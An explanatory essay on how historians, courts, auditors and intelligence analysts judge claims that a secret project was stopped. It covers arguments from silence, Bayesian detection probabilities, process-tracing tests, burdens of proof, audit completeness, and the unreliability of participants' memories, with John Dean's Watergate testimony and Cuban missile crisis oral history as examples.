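# Evidence that a secret project was stopped before it was carried out

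## What has to be shown, and when missing evidence counts

Governments, armies and companies sometimes plan things in secret and later say they dropped the plan, never approved it or never took it seriously. Historians, courts, parliamentary committees, weapons inspectors and auditors have had to judge these claims, usually years later, when some of the papers are gone and the surviving participants contradict one another. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence, where a company or government may say it did not pursue a dangerous capability and outsiders must decide whether to believe it.

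A project that never went ahead leaves few traces, as does one that went ahead but was well concealed. An investigator who finds nothing in the files has learned something, but how much depends on who kept the files, what they would have written down, what has survived and how well the investigator looked.

### Five meanings of "stopped"

Nobody can test the claim without knowing how far the project got. A project can pass through five stages. It starts as an idea that somebody has or talks about. It becomes a proposal when somebody puts it to a person with the power to decide. Approval follows if that person agrees, and then preparation, when people spend money, recruit and build. The last stage is execution, the act the project was meant to carry out, such as a killing, a weapons test, a sale, or a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model).

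Saying that a secret project "was stopped" always means that it was not carried out, but it can mean at least five different things about the project's earlier stages. Evidence that would establish one of these may be useless for another.

| Meaning of "it was stopped" | Furthest stage | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever proposed it | Idea | A complete register of proposals that omits it; testimony from the people who would have received it | One draft, submission or set of minutes |
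| Somebody with authority refused it | Proposal | A dated refusal, ideally with a copy in the proposer's own files | A later approval by another route; spending on it |
| Somebody approved it and later revoked the approval | Approval | The approval, the revocation, and proof that the revocation reached the people who held the approval | Work that continues after the date of the revocation |
| The organisers prepared it and gave up | Preparation | Cancelled contracts, staff in new posts, a trail showing where the equipment went | Purchases or travel that only execution would explain |
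| The organisers suspended it | Approval or preparation | An order to pause, and repeated checks since then | Resumption at any later date |

Organisations do not always go through the stages in order. Subordinates may begin preparing a project before anyone approves it, so even if the leadership "never approved" it, somebody may have prepared it or even carried it out. The claim that a project was "never serious" describes what people had in mind rather than a stage the project reached. Before any document can support or contradict that claim, an investigator has to turn it into a claim about what people did, such as that they never submitted the project or never spent money on it.

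The further a project got, the more evidence stopping it should have left, because somebody has to write to contractors, move staff and dispose of equipment. An idea that nobody proposed involves no act of stopping, so the case that it went no further rests almost wholly on the absence of evidence. But a project with a budget and staff was closer to being carried out, so a careful investigator will be more suspicious of it from the start. Suspension is also harder to establish because the claim covers a period rather than an event, and it stops being true if work resumes.

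### When silence is evidence

Historians call the inference from a missing trace to a missing event the argument from silence. Langlois and Seignobos, in *Introduction to the Study of History*, a French manual that appeared in English in 1898, traced it to an everyday feeling: "If it were true, we should have heard of it." The argument assumes that if the event had occurred, a document mentioning it would exist. For that to hold without exception, somebody must have observed and written down every fact, and every record must have survived. Neither is normally the case, and Langlois and Seignobos concluded that the argument is invalid in most cases where people use it.

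They allowed historians to infer from the lack of any record that something did not happen, but only under two conditions. First, no document mentioning it can ever have existed, so the historian can conclude nothing where papers have been lost. They rejected the common assumption that lost papers held nothing of interest, because they thought survival was a matter of chance. Second, it must be something that people could not have failed to observe and record. They warned that people may know a fact well and still leave no record of it because the authorities prevent its publication, and they gave the secret acts of governments as their example.

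They did regard silence about a fact as conclusive in a document "in which it would naturally be mentioned". They described two sorts. In the first, the author set out to record every fact of a certain class and knew all of them. The *Notitia dignitatum*, a late Roman register of offices, covered all the provinces of the Empire, so a province missing from it did not exist at the time. In the second, the fact would have struck the author so forcibly that he would have had to mention it. Gregory of Tours could not have described the life of the Frankish kings without mentioning regular assemblies of the Frankish people, if there had been any.

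Modern counterparts of the Roman register include a numbered series of approvals, a payroll, and a log of every job run on a computing cluster. A modern counterpart of Gregory's history is the private diary of a minister who would have had to sign an order to kill somebody. The condition that the author knew all the facts is easy to forget. A clerk may accurately record every project that crosses their desk and still omit one they had no security clearance to see.

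A silence may also support some explanation other than "nothing happened". Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, uses the example of the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a watchdog does nothing when someone comes to the stable at night. Holmes infers from the silence that the dog knew the visitor. Similarly, an internal inspector may never have raised an alarm because there was nothing to see, or because the people running the project were colleagues whose authority the inspector took for granted.

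A speaker's motives also matter, particularly when a denial leaves something out. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* models a speaker who wants the audience to believe a claim but faces an outside constraint, such as a need to be accurate. If the speaker doesn't make the claim, the most likely reason is that the speaker doesn't believe it. Suppose a company would benefit from saying that nobody ever proposed a project, but its officers, speaking under oath, say only that the company did not carry it out. This omission is evidence that somebody proposed the project. The inference fails if the officers had another reason for the omission, such as a lawyer's instruction to answer only the question asked.

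### Putting numbers on silence

The philosopher Timothy McGrew turned these conditions into probabilities in "The Argument from Silence" (2014), and Milstead explains and extends the method in *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018). Supposing the event happened, McGrew asks how likely the author would have been to notice it, how likely an author who noticed it would have been to record it, and how likely the record would have been to survive and be known to historians today. The product of these three probabilities approximates the chance that we would have the evidence if the event had happened.

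The product of the three probabilities falls faster than most people expect. If someone begins evenly divided on whether the event occurred and each probability is 0.9, the silence raises the probability that it did not occur from 0.5 to 0.79. If each is 0.67, it rises to less than 0.6.

Milstead's own concern is second-hand silence. A Victorian critic, Walter Cassels, had argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the church historian Eusebius, who had read Papias, does not report that he did. Assessing this argument requires multiplying six probabilities, three for Papias and three for Eusebius. If all six are 0.95, the probability that Papias did not know the Gospels again rises from 0.5 to about 0.79. If all six are 0.6, the silence is almost no evidence. The same problem arises constantly with secret projects. When a committee reads classified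 files and publishes a summary that omits a project, every step between the event and the summary weakens the omission as evidence.

"Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence" (Elliott Sober, 2009) uses the law of likelihood to test the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Under that law, an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Sober's main example is the fossil record. If finding an intermediate fossil would support common ancestry between two species, then failing to find one must count against it to some degree. But fossils form so rarely that the failure was likely whether or not the species share an ancestor, so the ratio is close to 1 and the evidence is very weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise argues, in a passage that Econlib reprints, that absence of evidence is always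 some evidence of absence, and that its strength depends on how reliably the cause would have produced the sign. The slogan is therefore false as stated, though it is right to warn against concluding much from a weak search.

For a secret project, the calculation uses two numbers. The prior probability, p, is the chance that the project went ahead, as judged before considering the search results. The detection probability, d, is the chance that this particular search would have found a trace if the project had gone ahead. We assume for now that searchers never report a trace of a project that did not happen.

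An empty search can come about in two ways. Either the project went ahead and the searchers missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or the project did not go ahead, which has probability 1 − p. Together they come to p(1 − d) + (1 − p), or 1 − pd. The chance that the project went ahead, given that the searchers found nothing, is the first as a share of the total:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

In 1,000 cases with p at 0.3, the project went ahead in 300. If d is 0.5, searchers catch 150 of those and miss 150. They also find nothing in the 700 cases where the project didn't go ahead, which makes 850 empty searches. The probability that a project went ahead despite an empty search is therefore 150/850, about 0.18. If d is 0.9, searchers miss only 30, and the probability is 30/730, about 0.04.

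By Sober's ratio, an empty search multiplies the odds that the project was stopped by 1/(1 − d), which is 2 when d is 0.5 and 10 when d is 0.9. Reducing a suspicion of 0.3 that it was not stopped to 0.01 would take a search with d of almost 0.98, which few archives could support. Someone who starts with a suspicion of 0.7 would still be at about 0.54 after an empty search with d of 0.5, and at about 0.19 with d of 0.9. Two people who agree on every fact about a search can therefore still disagree about the project if they started with different views of the organisation.

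Assuming no false finds is safe enough when a search turns up nothing, but it matters a great deal when there is a find, because a memorandum may be forged, or genuine but misunderstood. If one search in ten would produce an apparent trace of a project that never existed, then with p at 0.3 and d at 0.5 a single find raises the probability only to about 0.68.

### A search that could not have succeeded

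The same arithmetic was used in the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Two ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders and heard nothing. Sonar searches of the ocean floor failed in August 2009 and again in April and May 2010. The BEA, the French bureau that investigates air accidents, then asked a group of analysts to map where the wreckage probably lay, taking account of all the earlier failures. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how they made the map. They scattered 75,000 points over the possible area and gave each a share of the probability. For every unsuccessful search, they multiplied each point's share by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the shares to add up to 1. This is the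 formula above, applied to many places at once. A team found the wreck on 3 April 2011, after a week of searching with the new map.

The wreck lay in water that the listening ships had apparently covered. A. H. Welsh, in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), points out that the beacons had failed, and that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated that area as already cleared. The *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) agrees that the right analysis includes both the possibility that the beacons were silent and the possibility that they were working but nobody heard them. It adds that the ships would very probably have detected working beacons. So d was high if the beacons were working and zero if they were silent, and the crews could not have found out which was true by listening longer.

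This is why repeated searches may add a great deal or nothing. Suppose three searches each have d of 0.5 and would fail for unrelated reasons, one in a ministry's archive, one in a supplier's accounts and one through interviews. The chance that all three would miss a real project is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, so if all three find nothing, the probability that the project went ahead drops from 0.3 to about 0.05. Now suppose that three teams read the same archive. There is an even chance that somebody removed every trace of the project from it, and if nobody did, any competent reader would find one. The first empty search lowers the probability to about 0.18. The second and third leave it there, because if a purge made the first team fail, the others will fail for the same reason. Langlois and Seignobos wrote that several presumptions pointing in one direction confirm each other. That is true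 only to the extent that the presumptions could have been wrong independently, and three inquiries that relied on one retired officer's papers provide little more evidence than one.

The analysts in the sea search knew that an aircraft had gone down, so any probability they took away from one patch of ocean had to go to another. A secret project, by contrast, may never have happened, so an empty search moves some probability to "it did not happen" and some to "it happened where nobody looked". An investigator who forgets the second possibility will treat the empty search as stronger evidence than it is.

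One objection is that nobody can measure p or d for an event that happened once or not at all. The philosopher John Lange raised it in 1966. As Milstead quotes him, it may be impossible to determine what the probability would be, or even whether it would be favourable, and he thought historians would have to go on relying on hunches. Stone and his colleagues faced the same difficulty, since nobody could crash the aircraft a thousand times and plot the results, so they used openly subjective weights for their scenarios. Their map worked, which suggests that explicit guesses can be useful when there are no frequencies to consult, though it doesn't validate anyone's guess about a secret project. It is sensible to try a range of values and see whether the conclusion changes. If it holds for every d between 0.6 and 0.9, the exact figure is not worth arguing about, but if it changes at 0.7, the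 discussion should focus on how good the search was.

### Secrecy and destroyed records

Secrecy lowers d at every step that McGrew lists. Organisers tell fewer people, so fewer could notice. Those who know give orders by word of mouth or in euphemisms. They keep fewer copies and burn some of those. Access is a further step, since a surviving document may sit in a vault that the investigator cannot enter. For an ordinary government project, illustrative chances might be 0.95 that a potential record-keeper noticed it, 0.95 that they recorded it, 0.9 that the record survived and 0.9 that the searchers reached it. Then d is about 0.73, and an empty search lowers a prior of 0.3 to about 0.10. For a secret project, the chances might be 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Then d is about 0.19, and an empty search lowers the same prior only to about 0.26, even if the searchers worked equally hard.

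If an organisation had a policy of writing nothing down, its empty archive is only weak evidence that it stopped a project. This is true even if the policy was perfectly proper.

An organisation that destroyed its records may have been hiding only a proposal. Officials who discussed a crime and then decided against it have nearly as good a reason to burn the papers as officials who went through with it. Offices also destroy files on a schedule, or because they are moving. The weight of the destruction as evidence depends on how much more likely it was if the project went ahead than if it was stopped. Suppose the probability that the project went ahead was 0.3 before anyone learned of the destruction. If destruction had a probability of 0.8 in a project that went ahead and 0.6 in one that was stopped, learning of it raises the 0.3 to about 0.36. If the files were destroyed in a routine disposal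 that would have happened in either case, the probability stays at 0.3. Destruction also lowers d, the chance that a later search would find evidence of the project if it had gone ahead. It can therefore be weak evidence of what happened and still make it much harder for anyone to clear the organisation, as weapons inspectors found with Iraq's missing records.

A purge is hard to explain as routine if it begins the day after an investigator announces a visit, or if it removes a single folder from a numbered series. Brooks, writing on what he calls artificial silence, notes that where early and late documents in one series survive, a historian can sometimes see both that information was suppressed at the time and that it was removed later. He adds that suppression at the time is an exception to the rule that earlier evidence is better. He is also wary of official papers because officials bound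 by rules of loyalty leave criticism of their superiors out of reports. A file can be genuine, contemporary and complete in its numbering and still omit what matters, because the official who wrote it knew not to include it.

### Tests for single pieces of evidence

Few cases depend on missing evidence alone. Usually there are also some documents, payments and testimony, and investigators have to judge how strong each piece of evidence is. Political scientists use a method called process tracing to reconstruct how a particular decision came about. In his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by whether it must exist if a hypothesis is true and whether anything else would produce it.

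A hoop test is one that a hypothesis must pass to remain plausible. If the organisers gave up a project in May, payments to its main contractor should end soon afterwards. Continued payments would badly damage the claim, but an end to payments would not prove it, as the organisers may have moved the work to another account. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis, while failing one does little to weaken it. A dated cancellation order in the files of the field officers who received it, with their notes on sending the equipment back, would nearly settle the matter, since it is hard to see why such papers would exist if the work went on. Their absence would prove little, as many real cancellations happen by telephone. Van Evera also described doubly decisive evidence, which must exist if the hypothesis is true and would not exist otherwise, and "straws in the wind", which slightly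 favour one conclusion without settling anything. Participants' recollections of a general mood usually belong in this last category.

The calculation used for the empty search also works for the hoop and the smoking gun. We again start with a 0.3 probability that the project went ahead. For the hoop, we assume that payments would stop in 95 per cent of real cancellations and 60 per cent of projects that secretly continued. The probability then falls to about 0.21 if the payments stopped and rises to about 0.77 if they did not. For the smoking gun, we assume that investigators would find a cancellation order in 30 per cent of real cancellations and in 1 per cent of continued projects, where somebody planted it as cover. Finding the order lowers the probability to about 0.014, while failing to find it raises the probability only to about 0.38.

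Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, argue that researchers should drop the named tests and do this calculation openly. They used explicit probabilities to rework the evidence from a study of how democracies tax their economic elites, in which Fairfield had used the tests. They take a probability to express how strongly a reasonable person should believe something given limited information, so it can apply to an event that could not be repeated. Critics doubted whether researchers could carry out the method and whether its benefits were worth the effort. Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied with a much more favourable view. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports a remark by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys that the Bayesian form makes transparent the judgments researchers had to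 make anyway.

For secret projects, the explicit version has the clear advantage of making the investigator write down how probable the evidence would be if someone were trying to deceive. A cancellation order is a smoking gun only if forging one, or issuing one and then ignoring it, would have been rare. The example's figure of 1 per cent is too low where the organisers expected inspectors. At 15 per cent, the same document lowers the probability only to about 0.18, the same as an empty search with d of 0.5. The named tests hide this, because a document is still called a smoking gun after the circumstances that justified the label have changed.

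### Who has to prove it, and how firmly

When evidence leaves a question open, institutions need a rule about who loses. *Arguments from Silence* (The Critical Thinking Academy, 2024) quotes the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who distinguished two duties that are both called the burden of proof. The first is the duty of producing evidence. A party must offer enough for the jury to consider the issue, or the judge rules against that party. The second is the risk of non-persuasion, which applies later, if the jury has the case and remains unconvinced.

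If outsiders must prove that the project went ahead, the organisation wins when a search finds nothing, so the better it concealed its work, the safer it is. If the organisation must prove that it stopped, an honest one that dropped an idea early and kept no papers may lose. Wigmore's distinction allows a middle course, in which outsiders must first produce some sign that the project reached the proposal stage. The organisation, which holds the records, then loses if it cannot persuade its judges that it stopped.

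The standard of proof is a separate question. Civil courts in English-speaking countries ask which account is more probable than not. American courts require clear and convincing evidence for certain serious civil claims. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and judges generally refuse to attach a number to that standard. With p at 0.3 and d at 0.5, the probability that the project was stopped is 0.82. That would be enough for a civil court to find that it was stopped, but it would hardly be proof beyond reasonable doubt.

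An acquittal means that the prosecution failed to prove its case, not that the court found that nothing happened. Tuzet (2015), in *On the Absence of Evidence*, argues that missing evidence still has a role in legal reasoning, and a court may well infer that a claim is false when a thorough inquiry finds nothing to support it. But a court may also reject a claim merely because the party with the burden of proof did not meet it. A later writer who cites the judgment as proof that a project was stopped has to find out which of these the court did.

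United Nations commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions mostly ask whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that something happened. This standard is lower than a criminal court's, which suits bodies that cannot compel witnesses and often cannot enter the country concerned. Some have graded their findings. The UN-sponsored Truth Commission for El Salvador, which reported in 1993, rated its evidence on particular points as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient, where "sufficient" meant that more of the evidence supported the finding than contradicted it. When one of these bodies reports that it lacked reasonable grounds for a finding, it is saying only that the evidence was insufficient.

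American intelligence agencies distinguish how likely something is from how confident they are in that judgment. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the analytic standards that the Director of National Intelligence reissued in 2015, defines terms of likelihood by percentage range. "Very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99. Confidence is rated high, moderate or low, according to the quality of the sources and reasoning behind a judgment. Under the directive, analysts are not to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An agency can have high confidence that the chances are about even if excellent sources report that a leader has not made up his mind.

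The formula gives a likelihood, and confidence describes how far to trust the p and d that went into it. Two agencies may both calculate 0.82 for "they stopped", even though one tested its detection methods on known projects and the other guessed. When a new document appears, the first agency's figure will probably change little, while the second's could rise or fall sharply.

### Completeness, and what a signature is worth

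Company auditors face a milder form of the hidden-project problem every year and have detailed rules for it. They aim for reasonable assurance, which their standards describe as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Writers on AI audits have also proposed graded levels. Auditors test, among other things, whether what the accounts list really exists (existence) and whether the accounts leave anything out (completeness).

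Existence is the easier of the two to check, because the auditor knows from the list where to look. If the accounts show 2,000 machines, the auditor picks some entries and goes to see the machines. If 5 per cent of the entries are fictitious, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95 times in 100. But a sample from the list can't include a machine that somebody left off it, so for omissions the d of that search is zero, even if the auditor checks all 2,000 entries.

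To test whether a list is complete, an investigator starts with evidence from outside it and checks whether the list accounts for that evidence. International Standard on Auditing 500, in the version that took effect for accounting periods from December 2009, gives the example of a company's debts. Examining the recorded debts can show that some are overstated. To find unrecorded debts, the auditor looks at payments made after the year's end, unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements, and deliveries that match no invoice. Most of this evidence comes from someone other than the bookkeeper. A search for an undeclared project would similarly start with electricity bills, payrolls and shipping papers, and check whether each item belongs to an activity the organisation has declared. Inspectors apply the same principle in material accounting when they compare what a plant produced with what its owners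 declared, used or destroyed.

The method catches a project that shares suppliers, staff or buildings with the declared business, but a project that pays cash, employs people who are on no payroll and works at an address the auditor doesn't know may leave no trace in the outside records. How much weight to give an auditor's finding that the records are complete therefore depends on how hard it would have been to keep the project out of them. That would be easy for a scheme two people could carry out in a hotel room, but hard for one that needs a factory.

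Auditors must also obtain signed letters from management, called written representations, under International Standard on Auditing 580. In these letters, managers confirm, among other things, that they have given the auditor all the relevant information and that the company has recorded all its transactions. The standard treats the letters as necessary but not sufficient evidence of the matters they cover, and auditors must still look for other evidence.

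A signature is weak evidence of honesty because honest managers will almost always sign, and so will most managers who are hiding something, since a refusal would give them away. Suppose 99 per cent of the honest and 95 per cent of the dishonest sign. If the initial probability that managers are hiding something is 0.3, a signature lowers it to about 0.29, while a refusal raises it to about 0.68. In Van Evera's terms, the attestation is a hoop test. The auditing standard also treats failure as serious, requiring the auditor to decline to give an opinion on the accounts if managers will not confirm that they have met their basic responsibilities. Heavy penalties for a false signature make signing somewhat more informative. If they deter 30 per cent of dishonest managers from signing, a signature lowers the probability from 0.3 to about 0.23.

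Penalties do not help when a manager signs the letter in good faith without knowing about the project. Langlois and Seignobos required the person compiling a list to know everything that belonged on it, and the organisers of a secret project may have deliberately kept that knowledge from the person who signed.

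## How reliable participants' memories are: John Dean and the White House tapes

People who took part in a secret project know far more about it than a manager who signs a letter for the auditors. But they usually describe it from memory, often years later. Historians can seldom measure how accurate these accounts are, because they depend on testimony most where nobody kept a record. John Dean's testimony about President Richard Nixon is an exception. Dean described dozens of meetings in detail without knowing that a hidden machine had recorded some of them.

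Dean was counsel to President Nixon. On 17 June 1972 police arrested five men in the offices of the Democratic National Committee, in Washington's Watergate building. The men had planned to tap the telephones there for Nixon's re-election campaign. Senior White House officials tried to hide their own involvement, and some of the burglars received hush money. Dean's main task in this cover-up was to keep the investigation away from the White House. In June 1973 he described the cover-up to a Senate committee, starting with a 245-page statement. He had prepared it without notes or a diary, by going through newspaper cuttings in order and using each story to recall what he was doing at the time. Some writers called him "the human tape recorder".

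The committee then discovered that Nixon had been recording every conversation in the Oval Office. In 1974 Nixon published transcripts of some of them, partly hoping they would discredit Dean. In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser treated Dean's testimony and the transcripts as an accidental memory experiment. He could compare only two conversations, those of 15 September 1972 and 21 March 1973, because they were the only ones Dean had described that had an apparently unedited transcript.

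### Two meetings with Nixon

On 15 September a grand jury indicted the five burglars and two minor figures, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, but nobody more senior. Nixon called Dean in that afternoon. Nine months later, Dean testified that Nixon had asked him to sit down and said that the chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, had kept him posted on Dean's work. According to Dean, Nixon praised that work and seemed pleased that the case had stopped with Liddy. Dean said he had answered that he could not take the credit and that the matter might one day unravel.

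According to the transcript, neither man said any of this in the opening part of the meeting, where Dean placed it. Later in the meeting Dean predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise", the opposite of what he remembered predicting. Nixon did eventually compliment him on "putting your fingers in the leaks", a striking phrase that Dean forgot. Dean also attributed to Nixon a remark about J. Edgar Hoover, the former director of the FBI, though Dean himself had brought up Hoover's name.

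Dean was still right about what mattered to the committee. He and Haldeman talked freely about the cover-up in front of Nixon, who asked occasional questions and never seemed surprised. The real conversation was as incriminating as the one Dean described, so Neisser doubted that Dean was lying. He thought Dean had remembered the meeting as it should have gone, with Nixon grateful and Dean far-sighted.

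Cross-examination did not expose these errors. When Senator Howard Baker pressed Dean for Nixon's exact words, Dean at first admitted that Nixon's pleasure about Liddy was "an inference of mine". But as Baker kept pressing, Dean became more definite and insisted that he had used the word "contained" to Nixon, though it appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser suspected that the questioning made Dean more credible overall, because he seemed to remember the gist of a conversation well and an occasional phrase exactly.

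Dean remembered his meeting with Nixon on 21 March 1973 much better. He had asked to see Nixon privately to explain how serious things had become, and he spoke for most of an hour. His testimony got the gist of that hour right, including his warning of a "cancer" close to the presidency, a phrase he had prepared the day before and used more than once in the meeting. But he embellished the warning, telling the senators he had said the cancer would kill the president if nobody removed it.

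Haldeman then came in, and the three men talked for another 45 minutes. Dean's account of that day included almost nothing from this part of the conversation. Nixon had said repeatedly, both before and after Haldeman arrived, that he could raise a million dollars for the burglars. Dean remembered this but dated it to 13 March, eight days earlier. He even told the senators that Nixon had rolled back his chair and leaned over to Haldeman as he said it. The transcript of the 13 March meeting contains no such remark by Nixon.

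Dean testified about the March meeting three months after it took place and about the September meeting nine months after. The longer delay cannot fully explain why he remembered the September meeting less accurately, because he recalled the first hour of the March meeting well and the rest of it badly. Neisser explained the accurate recall by repetition, since Dean had rehearsed his report and Nixon had made the million-dollar offer many times. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for a memory that seems to be of one event but represents a series of similar ones. Dean had remembered what was constant from one meeting to the next, such as who knew of the cover-up and what Nixon was willing to do, and had assigned it to particular meetings.

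This makes it harder to establish from participants' memories that a project was stopped. People may discuss a plan for months, but somebody cancels it once, perhaps in a sentence. If Neisser was right, participants will remember the plan and its supporters better than the cancellation. They may also remember giving a warning that they only wish they had given, as Dean did, or attach a refusal to the wrong proposal. Nixon rejected the burglars' demand for executive clemency with the words "it is wrong, that's for sure", but he never said this about paying them. A witness who remembered the words but forgot what they referred to could have reported that Nixon rejected the payments, which he favoured.

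The study is limited to one ambitious man and two conversations out of dozens. Neisser guessed that Dean reconstructed more than most people would, since he had a lot at stake and a high opinion of his own role. The transcripts also leave out gestures, so Nixon may have waved Dean to a chair. But the main finding, that a witness can be right about a conspiracy and wrong about nearly every sentence he reports from it, does not depend on Neisser's reading of Dean's character.

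### Remembering what was only imagined

Unlike Dean, a participant in an abandoned project may have pictured the planned act many times without performing it, and his memory of picturing it may later resemble a memory of doing it.

*Fact and fantasy* (Johnson, Taylor and Raye, 1977) tested a simple form of this confusion in two experiments with 40 people each. In the first, students saw common words two, five or eight times and had to recall each word and write it down two, five or eight times. Half then estimated how often they had seen each word, and they gave higher estimates for words they had recalled more often. In the second experiment, recalling a word silently had the same effect, though a weaker one. The students had not completely confused seeing a word with recalling it. In the first experiment, estimates of how often a word had been tested tracked the true number of tests more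 closely than estimates of how often it had been seen.

Johnson and Raye proposed in 1981 that people usually distinguish memories of real events from memories of imagined ones by weighing what the memories contain. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and surroundings, while memories of imagined ones contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them. On this theory, a planner who worked out an operation laboriously on paper should find it fairly easy to remember that it was only a plan. A planner who rehearsed it in his mind until he could picture it without effort should find it harder.

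Later experiments used actions instead of words. Goff and Roediger ran two in *Imagination inflation for action events* (1998). In the first session, people heard instructions such as "break the toothpick", and carried out some of the actions, imagined others and merely listened to the rest. Between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined performing actions one, three or five times, including some new ones. Finally, they had to say which actions came from the first session and whether they had performed them then. The more often they had imagined an action, the more likely they were to remember performing it when they had not. Thomas and Loftus (2002), in *Creating bizarre false memories through imagination*, found the same with 210 participants, a two-week delay and actions as odd as sitting on dice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Grand Illusions Of Memory*,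 people in such experiments claim about 15 per cent of the time to have performed actions they only imagined.

Imagining can also create false memories of what other people did. For *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, researchers took participants on a walk round a campus. Some performed or imagined actions themselves, and others watched the experimenter perform them or imagined the experimenter doing so. Imagining an action just once led some participants to falsely remember, two weeks later, that they or the experimenter had performed it.

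People seem much less likely to misremember a performed action as imagined than the reverse. In *Can false denials turn fact into fiction?*, 30 people repeatedly lied about actions they had performed, and none of them later misremembered a performed action as one they had only imagined. After falsely admitting to actions they had only imagined, some did later report having performed them. The sample is small, and imagining the actions, rather than falsely admitting to them, may have caused these errors. Still, the results suggest that an honest participant who misremembers is more likely to say that a project went further than it did than to say that it stopped early. When a participant who must have known denies something that happened, lying is therefore a likelier explanation than faulty memory.

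### Witnesses who talk to one another

Former colleagues meet at reunions and read each other's memoirs, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears. In *Memory conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed the two members of each pair different videos of the same crime, each containing details that the other lacked. Some pairs, but not others, discussed the crime before each person separately wrote down what they remembered. Of those who had talked, 71 per cent reported at least one detail that they could only have learned from the discussion. The researchers found no difference between people aged 18 to 30 and those aged 60 to 80.

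*When Eyewitnesses Talk, Justice Is Distorted*, from the Association for Psychological Science, explains that witnesses borrow more from a companion who seems confident or expert, and that they also consider the social consequences of disagreeing. In a government department or a company, the confident expert is often the person who ran the project.

The effect on the calculation from the previous section can be large. Suppose the probability that a project went ahead is 0.3, and a former official would say it was cancelled in 80 per cent of cases where it was and 40 per cent of cases where it went ahead. If one official says it was cancelled, the probability that it went ahead falls to about 0.18. If a second official independently says the same, it falls to about 0.10. But if there is a 70 per cent chance that the second adopted the first one's story, it falls only to about 0.16. The 70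 per cent is an illustration, since the experiment did not measure how often one person adopts another's whole account.

### From the laboratory to retired officials

Nobody has shown in an experiment that an official can come to believe he carried out a killing or a weapons test that he only planned. The actions in these studies, such as breaking a toothpick, were trivial and numerous, and they had no consequences that would help people remember them. Someone who arranged a killing would probably remember the aftermath as well, and there would be a body. Studies of imagined childhood events use weightier material, but according to the review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, they typically measure whether people grow more confident that an event happened, not whether they remember it.

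So the 15 per cent and the 71 per cent are not error rates for retired ministers. But the conditions that produced the errors are more severe in real cases. The longest delay in the action experiments was two weeks, whereas officials may speak after thirty years of retelling. Werner Heisenberg and Niels Bohr, for instance, gave irreconcilable accounts of their wartime conversation about atomic weapons. Unlike the volunteers, officials also have reputations to protect and sometimes fear prosecution. They are least likely to misremember whether a large project was carried out at all, and much more likely to misremember who proposed it, who objected, and in which month the work ended. A claim that somebody stopped a project usually depends on such details.

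### Documents and participants in one room

In the 1980s the psychologists James Blight and janet Lang began developing a method they called critical oral history. Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs describes it as combining former decision-makers' memories, declassified documents from all the governments involved, and scholarly analysis. Participants have the documents in front of them while historians and former opponents question their accounts. The first conference, in Florida in March 1987, gathered President Kennedy's surviving aides to discuss the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Later conferences included Soviet and Cuban veterans.

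One of these conferences, held in Moscow in January 1989, corrected the official American account of how the crisis ended. The Kennedy administration had always denied trading its Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, denied it in cables to ambassadors, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, denied it to Congress. Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days*, was vague on the point. According to Thomas Blanton's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, Anatoly Dobrynin, the former Soviet ambassador, cited his own secret cables at the conference and said that Robert Kennedy had explicitly offered him the trade. Theodore Sorensen, the Kennedy aide who had edited the memoir, then admitted that he had cut a "very explicit" reference to it from the manuscript. Dobrynin's cable of 27 October 1962 became public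 in 1994 and supported his account.

At the 1987 conference, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, also read aloud a letter from Rusk about a plan that was never carried out. It said that on the most dangerous night of the crisis Kennedy had arranged for Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, to stand ready to have the UN secretary-general propose the missile trade in public. Khrushchev settled the next day, before the plan was needed. Blanton accepts the story. Transcripts of Kennedy's discussions on the day before the settlement show him leaning towards a trade, so he might well have wanted such a plan, but they don't show that he made one. Blanton's only evidence for the plan itself is Rusk's letter, written some 24 years later, long after Kennedy had died.

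Critics of the method, including the Cold War historian Mark Kramer, objected that participants misremember and use such occasions to shape how others see the past. Conferences also carry the danger that Gabbert's experiment exposed, because witnesses can pick up details from each other's accounts or from documents. Before the Havana conference of 1992, the organisers compiled the letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev into a briefing book. Fidel Castro stayed up all night reading them, so nothing he said the next day about the two leaders' bargaining could independently confirm the letters.

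For *What's so Critical About Critical Oral History?* (2024), a historian of Finnish diplomacy interviewed seven retired officials, six Finnish and one American. Each official first gave their own account. The interviewer then showed them documents from the time, many of which the officials had written themselves, and watched how the account changed. If Blight and Lang had similarly taken a written statement from each participant before sending out any papers, readers could now separate what people remembered from what they had just read.

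### Weighing accounts that conflict

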